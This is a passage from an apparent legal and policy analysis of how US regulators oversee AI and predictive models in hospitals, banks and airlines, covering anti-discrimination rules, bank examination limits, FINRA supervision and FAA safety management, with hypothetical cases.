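The survey figures that Palmieri and colleagues cite, 61% for accuracy checks and 44% for bias checks, come from *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), in which Nong and colleagues analyzed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models.

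Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built some models themselves. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 79% got some from the company that supplied their records software. HTI-1 covered these companies, so despite its gaps the rule reached the most common source of such models.

A later federal analysis, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024*, reports more favorable figures. In the 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82% said they evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. The difference may come partly from how each analysis counted hospitals that had tested only some of their models. Both analyses rely on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital could truthfully answer yes after a test as small as the one with 50 sepsis patients.

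The 2024 survey also found that 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Some of the hospitals least able to test a tool therefore don't have one yet. If they start buying AI after December 28, they will have no federal right to the developer's data. Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reports that health organizations told HHS they wanted help evaluating AI tools and putting governance in place.

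### The anti-discrimination duty

One federal rule already requires hospitals to oversee some of their AI. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 an HHS regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applied that ban to "patient care decision support tools." The term covers anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, from a paper chart to Epic's sepsis model, but not software used for other purposes, such as scheduling staff.

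The regulation bars hospitals from discriminating on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of these tools. Hospitals must also make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs. For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties on May 1, 2025.

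All three parts still apply. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but it left the duties on decision tools in place for other grounds of discrimination. A year later ONC cited the anti-discrimination rule as a reason hospitals could do without model cards. Enforcement may be light, however, because an April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate. Most complaints about a biased algorithm would be of this kind.

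The two duties to make reasonable efforts also have a weaker legal basis than the hypothetical Medicare condition. Section 1557 doesn't mention decision tools or require anyone to search for risks. HHS relied on its general authority to issue regulations implementing the section, which Hickman and Wildermuth would probably class as a housekeeping power. The ban on discriminating through software is safer, because the section already prohibits discrimination.

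HTI-1 made the second duty fairly easy to meet for certified software, because developers had to say whether a tool used race, sex or age. A hospital can still comply without that information, because the regulation requires only reasonable efforts. The hospital can ask the developer, read published studies and inspect the data fields that feed the model. When HHS adopted the regulation, it said it would consider a hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools, and what the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination. A small hospital that asked Epic for the inputs, kept a record of the request and got no answer would have a good defense.

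Its patients would be no better protected, though, and a list of inputs would not always reveal the problem. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used tool that selected patients for extra care. The tool predicted what each patient would cost, without using race as an input. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the tool rated Black patients as less in need. Correcting this would have raised their share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

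A hospital with such a tool could search honestly for racial inputs and find none. It would then have no further duty to reduce the risk, though the general ban would still apply. To discover the bias, it would have to compare the scores with how sick its own patients were, and it would need enough patients in each group for a reliable comparison.

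## Bank examination of AI use

Federal regulators have expected banks to test their prediction models since 2011, long before hospitals had any similar duty. They mostly enforced this without a binding rule. An examiner who thought a bank had neglected its lending model told the bank to fix the problem, and the bank usually did. In 2026 the regulators gave up much of this informal power, so a bank can now oversee its AI poorly for some time before a federal examiner can make it change anything. Regulators could reverse this by writing a rule, which banking law gives them good authority to do.

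Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises 986 institutions, mainly national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises about 2,700 institutions, most of them state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system.

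### From a finding to an order

If an examiner discovers that nobody has checked a bank's lending model for four years, the bank can't refuse to discuss it. The examiner raises the problem with the managers and, if it is serious enough, writes a "matter requiring attention" (MRA). The bank's board must then see the finding, the managers must correct the problem, and the examiner checks the correction before closing the MRA.

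A court would not enforce an MRA as it would an order. The OCC and FDIC derive MRAs from their general power to examine banks, and in the Federal Register (2026) they trace the practice back at least to the OCC's 1951 instructions to examiners. Banks comply mainly because ignoring an MRA can lead to a poor management rating or formal enforcement under 12 U.S.C. 1818. Examiners rate each bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS), and a poor management rating can keep the bank's parent company out of new lines of business.

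Section 1818 lets a regulator order a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice or a violation of law. The bank can demand a hearing and then appeal to a federal court, but most banks consent to the order. An order can require the bank to repay customers, limit its growth or employ qualified officers, and the regulator can insist on approving those officers. A regulator that proved an unsafe practice could therefore make a bank hire a competent head of AI, even without a general rule on AI. A regulator can also fine a bank for each day that certain unsafe practices continue, and the FDIC can end a bank's deposit insurance.

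The OCC used section 1818 this way after traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office lost more than $6 billion in 2012. The bank had adopted a new risk model that made their positions look safer than they were, and part of the calculation ran on error-prone spreadsheets. In January 2013 the OCC ordered the bank to improve its controls and listed poor model risk management among the failings. The OCC didn't need a regulation on how to test that kind of model, but its order came after the bank had lost the money.

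A second statute, 12 U.S.C. 1831p-1, has since 1991 required the agencies to set standards for banks' internal controls, information systems, internal audits and several other matters, together with "such other operational and managerial standards as the agency determines to be appropriate". The agencies can adopt a standard as a regulation or as a guideline. A bank's regulator must demand a corrective plan if the bank fails to meet a regulation, and may demand one if it fails to meet a guideline. A bank that doesn't submit an acceptable plan, or doesn't carry it out, faces an order, and the regulator doesn't have to show that the bank's conduct was unsafe or unsound.

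### Model risk management

Model risk management is a bank's process for testing, approving and monitoring the quantitative models it relies on. The Federal Reserve and the OCC set out expectations for it in April 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7, which the FDIC adopted in 2017. The agencies told banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers test them, and review each model regularly. SR 11-7 was not a regulation, but large banks built departments around it because examiners checked for the practices it described.

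On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Most of the technical advice survived. For example, when a bank builds a model to predict which borrowers will default, the developers should write down the model's purpose, then test it on loans they did not use to build it and on loans from a different period. Experts independent of the developers, and senior enough to force changes, should look for flaws in the design. The guidance calls this review "effective challenge".

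Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with what happens. If the model predicted 200 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and 320 defaulted, the bank would have to consider adjusting or rebuilding it. A large lender has thousands of outcomes to learn from, which is an advantage over a small hospital. But it may wait years for bad loans to show up, while a hospital learns within days whether a patient had sepsis.

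The agencies apply the same principles to models that a bank buys. The supplier may keep its code and data secret, but the bank should still find out how the model works, what data went into it and how well it performs. Hospitals are about to lose their federal right to much of this information. Banks never had an equivalent right, though a large bank can often negotiate for the information.

SR 26-2 is much weaker than its predecessor in other respects. The agencies aimed it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They left out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance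 still covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but each bank has to work out its own controls for a chatbot that discusses loans with them.

The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of its effort to reduce unnecessary burden. It added in its notice to banks (OCC, 2026) that the agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The American Banker commentary *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agreed that the old framework was poorly suited to large language models and had slowed careful banks down, but objected that the agencies had put nothing in its place. Examiners would still ask how a bank monitors its chatbot, and the bank would not know what answer they wanted.

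GAO found that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which means that the agencies should have sent it to Congress. The American Banker commentary also cites this finding, and infers from it that the guidance carried the full weight of a rule whatever the agencies called it. That inference goes too far, because the Act defines "rule" broadly enough to include many nonbinding statements. A bank that ignored SR 11-7 still broke no law.

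### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4, 2026, when it published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic AI, and the OCC prepared it with the help of AI. It has sixteen components organized into six pillars. Two components, human controls and cybersecurity, each belong to two pillars.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
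|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the bank allows the system to do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if the system gets something wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | How the bank prevents unsafe or unauthorized actions | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Governance and accountability, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting |
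| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep operating | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, suppliers, internal audit |

The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, with less weight given to how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The framework illustrates how a bank could sort uses into risk tiers. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the bank could consider how much harm a wrong decision would do, whether anyone could reverse it, how independently the system acts and how sensitive its data is.

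The framework describes two forms of human oversight. With a human in the loop, an employee approves each output before the bank uses it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while an employee monitors it and can intervene. The choice depends partly on volume. If an agent handled 20,000 customer chats a day and each took two minutes to approve, the bank would need about 83 employees working eight-hour days, so it would probably put a human on the loop instead. Morrison Foerster notes that the monitoring employee should have the authority and "practical ability to intervene", which is hard to have without training.

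According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC said that it was not setting expectations or enforceable standards, and that it did not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. The framework is worded cautiously throughout, stating for example that a bank "may" keep an inventory and "may" name accountable executives. The OCC also told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

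The framework will still affect examinations. An examiner who has read it will probably ask who is accountable for a chatbot and how the bank would shut it down, and the bank has to answer. The examiner's options after a bad answer depend on a different document, which took effect two days before the framework came out.

### The new limits on examiners

The statute does not define "unsafe or unsound practice", so for decades courts often relied on a description that John Horne, a federal savings regulator, gave Congress in 1966. Horne described it as conduct that was contrary to accepted standards of prudent operation and whose "possible consequences", if it continued, would be abnormal risk, loss or damage. This standard let regulators act on a danger before it was likely to cause a loss.

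The OCC and FDIC adopted a narrower definition in a joint rule that took effect on November 2, 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), it is the first binding regulatory definition of the term. The bank's conduct must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. In addition, one of the following must be true:

- the conduct has already materially harmed the bank's financial condition
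- it is likely to do so if it continues
- if it continues, it is likely to present a material risk of loss to the fund that insures deposits.

Harm to financial condition means losses or other damage to the bank's capital, assets, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Damage to its reputation doesn't count unless it has financial effects. The agencies refused to put a number on "likely" or "material", but said that a mere possibility of harm is not enough.

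MRAs now have a similar test with a lower threshold. An examiner must reasonably expect material financial harm under current or foreseeable conditions, but the harm doesn't have to be likely. An examiner can also issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking law or regulation without showing material financial harm. Anything less serious is a "supervisory observation", which the bank can ignore. Examiners can't require a plan in response to an observation, track whether the bank acts on it, or turn it into an MRA just because the bank did nothing. Even ignoring an MRA is no longer an unsafe practice in itself, so the regulator must show that the underlying conduct meets the definition of one.

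The agencies argued in the Federal Register that examiners had spent too much time on policies and paperwork and too little on the risks that cause banks to fail. They cited the failures of March 2023, including that of Silicon Valley Bank, which had lost heavily on its investments as interest rates rose. They also wanted a consistent national standard and more discretion for bank managers. The OCC expects the decline in MRAs to save the banks it supervises more than $100 million a year.

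Several of the 36 comments opposed the proposal. Some critics objected that examiners who must wait until material harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it. Others argued that weak policies and procedures give early warning of financial trouble, and that the rule would make it harder to deal with unlikely but very damaging events. The agencies replied that an MRA requires a lower probability of harm than an enforcement order, so examiners could have used an MRA in 2022 to warn Silicon Valley Bank about rising interest rates. On early warnings, the agencies said only that the critics had not demonstrated the link and that the agencies' own experience suggested otherwise.

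The reply about Silicon Valley Bank is reasonable for familiar dangers such as interest rates, because an examiner can calculate their effects on a bank's investments. It is less convincing for AI. Nobody has decades of data on how often an unsupervised agent fails or what a failure costs, so an examiner will find it hard to show that material harm is reasonably foreseeable. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap their new limits on examiners, warning that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026), by the former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve Bank, is more optimistic and argues that examiners already have tools they can use on banks' AI.

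The Federal Reserve did not join the rule. Crowell & Moring explains that the Fed adopted a similar standard for MRAs, but only as guidance, which it could withdraw far more easily than a rule.

### A customer-service agent with no trained overseer

A hypothetical national bank with $50 billion in assets uses a generative AI agent to answer customers' questions. The agent handles 20,000 chats a day and can refund up to $50 in fees without anyone's approval. Nobody at the bank has been trained to oversee it. After six months the bank has found no losses, and an OCC examiner arrives.

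The examiner can ask for the agent's records, test results and permissions, and can interview the people who installed it. The new rule does not affect these powers. If the examiner asks who would notice a wave of mistaken refunds, the bank may be persuaded to appoint someone to watch for them.

If the bank does nothing, the examiner needs grounds for an MRA. The simplest would be a violation of law, but no federal banking law or regulation specifically requires a trained overseer for an AI agent. The agent might have broken some other law, for example by wrongly telling customers that they couldn't dispute an unauthorized transfer. But the OCC would not issue an MRA to a bank of this size for breaking a federal consumer financial law, because Congress gave that job to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The OCC could act on the violation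 at a smaller bank.

If there is no violation, the examiner must first show that running the agent with no trained overseer is contrary to accepted standards of prudent operation. That claim is plausible, because a bank would be unlikely to leave a human call center without a supervisor. But the bank can answer that SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, that the OCC's framework sets no expectations, and that the agencies have said prudence does not require best practice.

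Financial harm is the bigger obstacle. If every chat ended in a mistaken $50 refund, the bank would lose $1 million a day. Suppose it has $5 billion in capital and earns $500 million a year. One day of these errors would cost 0.02% of its capital, but a month would cost $30 million, or 6% of its annual earnings, which might well be material. Without an overseer, an error that would last a day at a well-run bank could last a month at this one. However, the examiner would need facts to show that such an error was reasonably foreseeable, and six months without a known loss suggests it was not.

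The examiner could probably issue only a supervisory observation. An observation could still affect the bank's management rating, so Crowell & Moring advises banks to keep tracking observations and record why they accept a risk. That effect may also weaken, because in May 2026 a council of federal regulators proposed tying CAMELS ratings more closely to financial condition.

The result would change if the agent could do more damage. In the Federal Register, the agencies give outdated operating systems and missing security updates as examples of weaknesses that attackers exploit and that can be hard to offset with other controls. An agent that a stranger could trick into moving large sums would be a similar weakness. An examiner could also justify an MRA more easily at a larger and more complex bank, because the agencies lower the threshold for material harm as a bank's risks increase.

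Harm to customers alone would not be enough. In *Gulf Federal*, a 1981 case that the agencies cite, a savings association had calculated interest in a way that its loan contracts did not allow. Its regulator called this unsafe because the public might lose confidence in the association. A federal appeals court rejected that reasoning because it would let regulators police the fairness of any contract. An agent that gives customers bad advice at no cost to the bank presents the same difficulty, as it did even before the new rule.

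### The sample requirement for banks

Issuing the sample requirement as guidance would raise few legal problems but probably achieve little. The agencies could publish it quickly, and much of it would repeat suggestions already in SR 26-2 and the OCC's framework. But under regulations the agencies adopted in 2021, examiners do not criticize a bank for failing to follow guidance, so the bank with the untrained overseer could change nothing.

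A binding standard under section 1831p-1 would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. Congress told the agencies to set operational and managerial standards, named internal controls and information systems as subjects, and let each agency decide which further standards are "appropriate". Under Loper Bright, agencies still have discretion when a statute uses this kind of wording. Duties to keep an inventory of AI tools and have a system for testing them would also survive the narrow approach that Justice Thomas took to the Medicare catch-all, because they closely resemble the subjects listed in the statute.

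The new definition of "unsafe or unsound practice" would not prevent the agencies from adopting the standard. The agencies stated that the definition does not apply to their rulemaking, and that the standards required by section 1831p-1 are separate. The standard would also be unlikely to raise a major question, because banks have long had to manage the risks of their computer systems.

Each of the five duties has a model in existing bank supervision:

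| Duty | Existing model | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Named officer | OCC guidelines require the largest banks to have a chief risk executive | A small bank may have nobody suitable |
| Inventory | SR 26-2 describes model inventories as common practice | AI is now part of much ordinary office software |
| Local testing | Validation of credit and other models | Generative AI can answer the same question differently each time |
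| Staff training | Information security guidelines require banks to train staff | Few, since banks already run such courses |
| Incident records | Banks must report serious computer incidents within 36 hours | Deciding which AI errors count |

The law against money laundering requires banks to have a compliance officer, ongoing staff training and independent testing, which resemble three of the five duties. A challenger could argue that when Congress wants banks to have a program of this kind, it requires one by statute. But Congress wrote that law for a different purpose, and nothing in it limits the standards that agencies may set under section 1831p-1.

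The agencies would have to justify the standard as a way to keep banks safe. They said in September that harm to consumers, apart from violations of law, was beyond the authority behind their new rule, and anyone challenging the standard would quote that statement. They should therefore rely on the losses, lawsuits and withdrawals that a badly supervised agent could cause. They would also have to explain why weak procedures now deserved a binding rule when the agencies had recently played down their importance. Courts allow an agency to change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons.

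Local testing would again be the hardest duty to justify for small organizations. Of the FDIC's roughly 2,700 banks, 1,978 have no more than $850 million in assets. A bank of that size usually rents its software and could learn little from testing a chatbot without other banks. The standard could let small banks share test results, or rely on the supplier's tests if they checked those results against a sample of their own customers' questions.

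With such a regulation in force, the examiner in the earlier example would no longer have to predict a material loss, because the bank would be violating a banking regulation, which is itself a ground for an MRA. The agencies say they will issue MRAs only for "substantive" violations, such as those that are systemic or have more than a minimal effect on customers. A bank's failure to train anyone to oversee its AI would probably qualify. If one employee were late with a course, the examiner could still require a correction, but not through an MRA.

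The agencies could also adopt the standard as a guideline. A bank that failed to meet it would not be violating a regulation, so the failure alone would not justify an MRA. However, the regulator could demand a plan under section 1831p-1 and enforce the plan with an order. A guideline would give regulators more discretion over small lapses, but a regulator that disliked the policy could choose not to ask for plans.

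Neither version is likely soon. A 2025 executive order generally requires an agency to identify ten existing regulations for repeal when it proposes a new one, and the current heads of the OCC and FDIC have just limited examiners' power to criticize procedures.

### State examiners

In September 2026, by contrast, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published a playbook on AI for state examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that it contains questions, lists of documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, not by assets. The four largest US banks have national charters, and federal law largely prevents states from examining national banks.

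The playbook covers financial technology companies as well as banks, according to PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026). Many of the technology companies lend or transfer money under state licenses and have no federal examiner who visits regularly. The playbook also covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). By November state regulators were making AI part of routine examinations and telling banks how to document their use of it, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

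The playbook is not a regulation either, but the new federal definition does not bind state examiners. If the bank with the untrained overseer had a state charter, a state examiner could write a formal finding, while an FDIC examiner might record only an observation for the same facts. State and federal examiners visit these banks jointly or in turn, so a bank could receive both within a couple of years. Crowell & Moring reports that state supervisors warned about inconsistent results and asked the agencies to wait for the Federal Reserve, but the agencies went ahead.

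### The companies that supply banks

A bank often rents an AI agent from a technology company, which controls how the agent works and when it changes. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets the bank's federal regulator regulate and examine certain services the company performs for the bank, as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days.

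Federal examiners already use this power to inspect the large processors that keep accounts and handle payments for thousands of banks. Medicare has no close equivalent, because CMS inspects hospitals but not software suppliers such as Epic. For small banks, the power to inspect suppliers could solve much of the testing problem, because examiners could review a supplier's tests once instead of asking hundreds of its customers to repeat them.

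The Act's reach over AI companies is uncertain. The services it lists include bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and "similar functions". An agent that answers questions about accounts and posts refunds probably does this kind of work. It is less clear whether the Act also covers a developer that licenses a general-purpose language model to the company that built the agent. The developer has no contract with the bank and may not know the bank exists. Since Loper Bright, a court would decide this without deferring to the regulators.

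The Act also lets the agencies issue regulations to carry out its purposes, which Hickman and Wildermuth would probably call a housekeeping power. The agencies have used it modestly, as in a 2021 rule that requires service companies to warn their client banks about computer incidents that seriously disrupt a service for four hours or more. Requiring similar reports of serious AI agent failures would be a small extension, but a rule that the agent be designed in a particular way would be much easier to challenge.

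### Brokers and FINRA

Brokerage firms already have a binding duty to supervise. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and approves most of its rules. Hospitals can switch accreditors, but almost every firm that sells securities to the public must belong to FINRA.

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the securities laws and FINRA's rules. The firm must write down its procedures, put a qualified, registered person in charge of each line of business, and inspect its offices. Other FINRA rules require it to test its supervisory procedures and train its staff. In 2024 FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, whether a firm builds a tool or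 buys it.

Suppose the $50 billion bank has a brokerage affiliate that uses the same agent to discuss investments with customers, again with no trained overseer. FINRA can discipline a firm for an inadequate supervisory system even if no customer has lost money and the firm has broken no other rule. It could fine the affiliate for an arrangement that would probably lead the bank's examiners to issue only an observation.

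Rule 3110 does not fit AI agents perfectly, because it refers to the firm's business and the people associated with it, and a software agent is not a person. FINRA would have to show that the firm had failed to supervise the business in which it used the agent, or the employees responsible for the agent. The rule also doesn't expressly require an inventory of AI tools. Because firms only need a reasonable system, a brokerage could argue that sampling a small share of the agent's chats was enough, at least until FINRA or the courts had decided some cases about AI.

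## Airline certificates, training and safety management

Airlines, like brokerage firms, already have a binding duty to supervise their own operations. The FAA requires an airline to look for hazards and control the risks before it introduces a new system that could affect flight safety, and then to keep checking that the controls work. The regulation covers an AI tool that plans flights or maintenance, although it does not mention AI. It is closer to the sample requirement than any federal rule for hospitals or banks.

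### From the statute to the cockpit

The FAA's power over airlines dates from a 1958 law. The current version, the U.S. Code's *§ 44701. General requirements*, requires the head of the FAA to set safety standards on subjects such as aircraft design, maintenance, fuel reserves and working hours. The list ends with "practices, methods, and procedures the Administrator finds necessary for safety in air commerce". A separate clause lets the FAA set minimum safety standards for any airline with an operating certificate.

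An airline gets its certificate by showing the FAA that it has the right equipment and can operate safely. Under the U.S. Code, the certificate must contain "terms necessary to ensure safety in air transportation".

The FAA issues each airline its own operations specifications, a longer document that contains the details. They list the airline's planes by registration number, its airports and its routes, and the airline may not use a plane or airport that isn't listed. They also set time limits for inspecting and overhauling parts, or the standards for determining those limits. *§ 119.49 Contents of operations specifications*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lets the FAA add "any other item the Administrator determines is necessary". The FAA already uses the specifications to control some software. For example, an airline needs an authorization in them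 before its pilots can replace paper charts with tablets.

The FAA also approves each airline's training program for pilots, flight attendants and dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. If it decides that an approved program is no longer adequate, it can order changes. The airline has 30 days to object, and an objection suspends the order until the FAA decides. A looser rule for mechanics requires airlines to keep maintenance staff informed about "new equipment in use". It is debatable whether a model that predicts when parts will fail counts as equipment.

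The newest requirement is a safety management system, a process for finding hazards, assessing and controlling risks, and checking that the controls work. In 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to require every airline to have one, and the FAA did so in 2015 in a regulation known as Part 5. The FAA's 2024 rule *Safety Management Systems* updated the requirements and extended them to more companies. Airlines had to meet the new version by May 28, 2025. Existing charter and commuter operators, and many aircraft manufacturers, have until May 28, 2027.

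The eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems* requires each airline to identify an "accountable executive" who has final authority over its flights and controls the money and staff needed to run them. That person must sign the safety policy, review the airline's safety performance and order action when it falls short.

### A fuel-planning tool, step by step

A hypothetical airline with 60 planes and 300 flights a day buys an AI tool that recommends how much extra fuel each flight should carry above the legal minimum. Fuel is heavy, so carrying less saves money. A dispatcher can accept or change the figure, and the dispatcher and the captain still share legal responsibility for planning the flight.

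Part 5 applies because this is a new system. The airline must first describe the tool's purpose, the conditions it will work in, the procedures around it, the people and equipment it needs, and its connections to other systems. The description would record that the tool uses weather forecasts and aircraft weights and that the developer trained it on five years of the airline's flights.

The airline then looks for hazards, meaning anything that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an accident or a less serious incident. It finds three:

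- The airline has only just started flying to one airport where summer storms often force planes to circle, so the training data contains few flights there.
- The weather feed could freeze without anyone noticing.
- Dispatchers could develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

The airline has to rate the risk of each hazard by how bad the result could be and how likely it is. It runs the tool silently for 90 days, as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis model, and compares the recommendations with what happened on 27,000 flights. With the recommended fuel, 54 of those flights would have landed with less than their 45-minute reserve, compared with 12 that did so with the fuel the dispatchers chose. A plane that is short of fuel has few options if the runway closes, so the airline judges the risk unacceptable. Part 5 requires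 the airline to have a process for making that judgment but lets it decide how much risk to accept.

The new airport accounts for 40 of the 54 flights, so the airline's first control stops the tool from recommending less than the usual fuel there. The second blocks any recommendation based on weather data more than an hour old. Part 5 requires the airline to evaluate whether these controls will make the risk acceptable before it puts them in place. When the airline reruns the 27,000 flights with the controls, low-fuel landings drop to nine. That is about as good as the dispatchers, though the numbers are too small to show that the tool is safer.

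Suppose the airline also writes into its operating manual that dispatchers must check the weather themselves before they accept a figure. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015) explains that an airline must follow the procedures in its required manual. The FAA could therefore enforce the airline's own rule on AI oversight against it.

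Before the airline starts using the tool, the dispatchers need to know about the new airport and the frozen weather feed, and when to override a recommendation. Part 5 only partly covers this, because it requires training for people's duties in the safety management system, not for each piece of software. The airline could make this training one of its risk controls, or the FAA could require it through the approved dispatcher program.

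After the launch, the airline must monitor its operations, audit them and investigate incidents. It also needs a confidential system for dispatchers to report strange recommendations without fear of punishment. It must keep the results of this work for at least five years. If the vendor releases a new version of the tool, the airline must repeat the risk steps, because Part 5 also covers revisions of existing systems.

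The airline must also warn the vendor about any hazard the vendor could fix, but Part 5 doesn't require a software company to respond unless it holds one of the listed FAA approvals.

A small airline with ten planes and 40 flights a day would learn less from the same test, because it would record only 3,600 flights in 90 days. At the rate the larger airline found before it added controls, about seven of those flights would have landed low on fuel. From seven cases, the airline might learn that something was wrong but not what. A 2024 law, reprinted with section 44701 in the U.S. Code, requires the FAA to consider how small operators can comply with safety management rules, including by "collectively monitoring for and addressing risks". The FAA would therefore have a clear basis for letting small airlines pool their test results. The hospital statute does not expressly provide one.

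A maintenance-planning tool would go through the same steps, but the airline's operations specifications would also limit how it could use the predictions. The airline could replace a pump early if the tool predicted that it would fail. To keep a pump in service past the limit in the specifications because the tool predicted that it would last longer, the airline would first have to ask the FAA to amend them, normally at least 15 days before the change, and persuade the agency that safety allows it.

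### Changing the rules for one airline

The FAA can also amend an airline's operations specifications on its own initiative. Suppose an inspector learns that dispatchers at the hypothetical airline accept nearly all of the tool's recommendations within seconds. The FAA could add a term barring the airline from releasing a flight on the tool's figure unless a dispatcher has calculated the fuel independently. It would have to determine that safety in air commerce and the public interest require the amendment, but it would not need a general rule on AI.

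LegalFix's *§ 119.51*, a copy of the regulation on such amendments, gives the procedure:

1. The local FAA office sends the airline the proposed amendment in writing.
2. The airline gets at least seven days to respond.
3. The office considers the response, then adopts all or part of the amendment or withdraws it.
4. An adopted amendment takes effect at least 30 days after the airline receives notice of it.
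5. Within those 30 days the airline can ask the head of the FAA's Flight Standards Service to reconsider, which suspends the amendment.

An amendment could therefore take effect in less than six weeks if the airline did not contest it. A contested amendment could take much longer, because the regulation sets no deadline for a decision on reconsideration. In an emergency the office can skip these steps and make the amendment effective on the day the airline receives it, but it must explain why the danger requires immediate action. An airline that loses inside the FAA can generally challenge the final order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

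The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 119.41 Amending a certificate* sets out a separate procedure for the FAA to change the operating certificate itself. The airline can appeal such a change to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA.

The FAA can amend an airline's operations specifications before the airline has lost any money or had an accident, and the amendment binds the airline. Bank examiners have no equivalent power. They can issue a matter requiring attention, but it does not bind the bank.

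But if the FAA put the same AI term into every airline's specifications, the airlines could argue that it had adopted a general rule without notice and comment. Industry groups raised a similar fear that inspectors would use Part 5 to impose new requirements one airline at a time. The FAA replied that it would go through rulemaking if it found a measure necessary for all airlines.

### The sample requirement for airlines

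Existing rules already cover much of the sample requirement where an AI tool affects flight safety:

| Duty | What airlines must already do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Named officer | Identify an accountable executive and enough managers to run the safety system | Nobody has to understand AI |
| Inventory | Analyze each new or revised system and keep the results while the controls remain relevant | No single list of AI tools |
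| Local testing | Assess the risk and evaluate controls before using them, then monitor operations | No express duty to test a tool on the airline's own flights |
| Staff training | Train dispatchers and flight crews in approved programs, and train staff for their safety management duties | No general duty to train everyone who uses an AI tool |
| Incident records | Investigate incidents, run a confidential reporting system and keep the results for five years | No duty to identify the incidents that involved AI |

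The inventory also has a gap for tools that an airline installed before it had a safety management system. The airline may never have analyzed these tools, and it doesn't have to until it revises them or discovers a hazard.

Part 5 also doesn't cover software unrelated to flight safety. Airlines complained in 2010 and 2011 that the proposed rule could reach parts of their business that the FAA does not oversee. The agency responded by limiting the rule to aviation activities and narrowing its definition of a hazard to conditions that could lead to an aircraft accident. The 2024 update added less serious incidents to that definition, but the rule still doesn't cover an AI tool that sets ticket prices or screens job applicants. As with hospitals, the sample requirement would have to exclude such tools.

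For tools that do affect flight safety, the FAA would have a good chance of defending a rule that filled the gaps. Section 44701 names a subject and lets the head of the FAA decide what is necessary, in nearly the same words as the Medicare catch-all. The aviation statute has no counterpart to Medicare's ban on supervising how providers operate. A judge who read the last item on the aviation statute's list in light of the earlier ones, as Justice Thomas did with the hospital list, would compare an AI fuel tool with fuel reserves and maintenance. The FAA's power to set minimum safety standards for airlines does not depend on that list.

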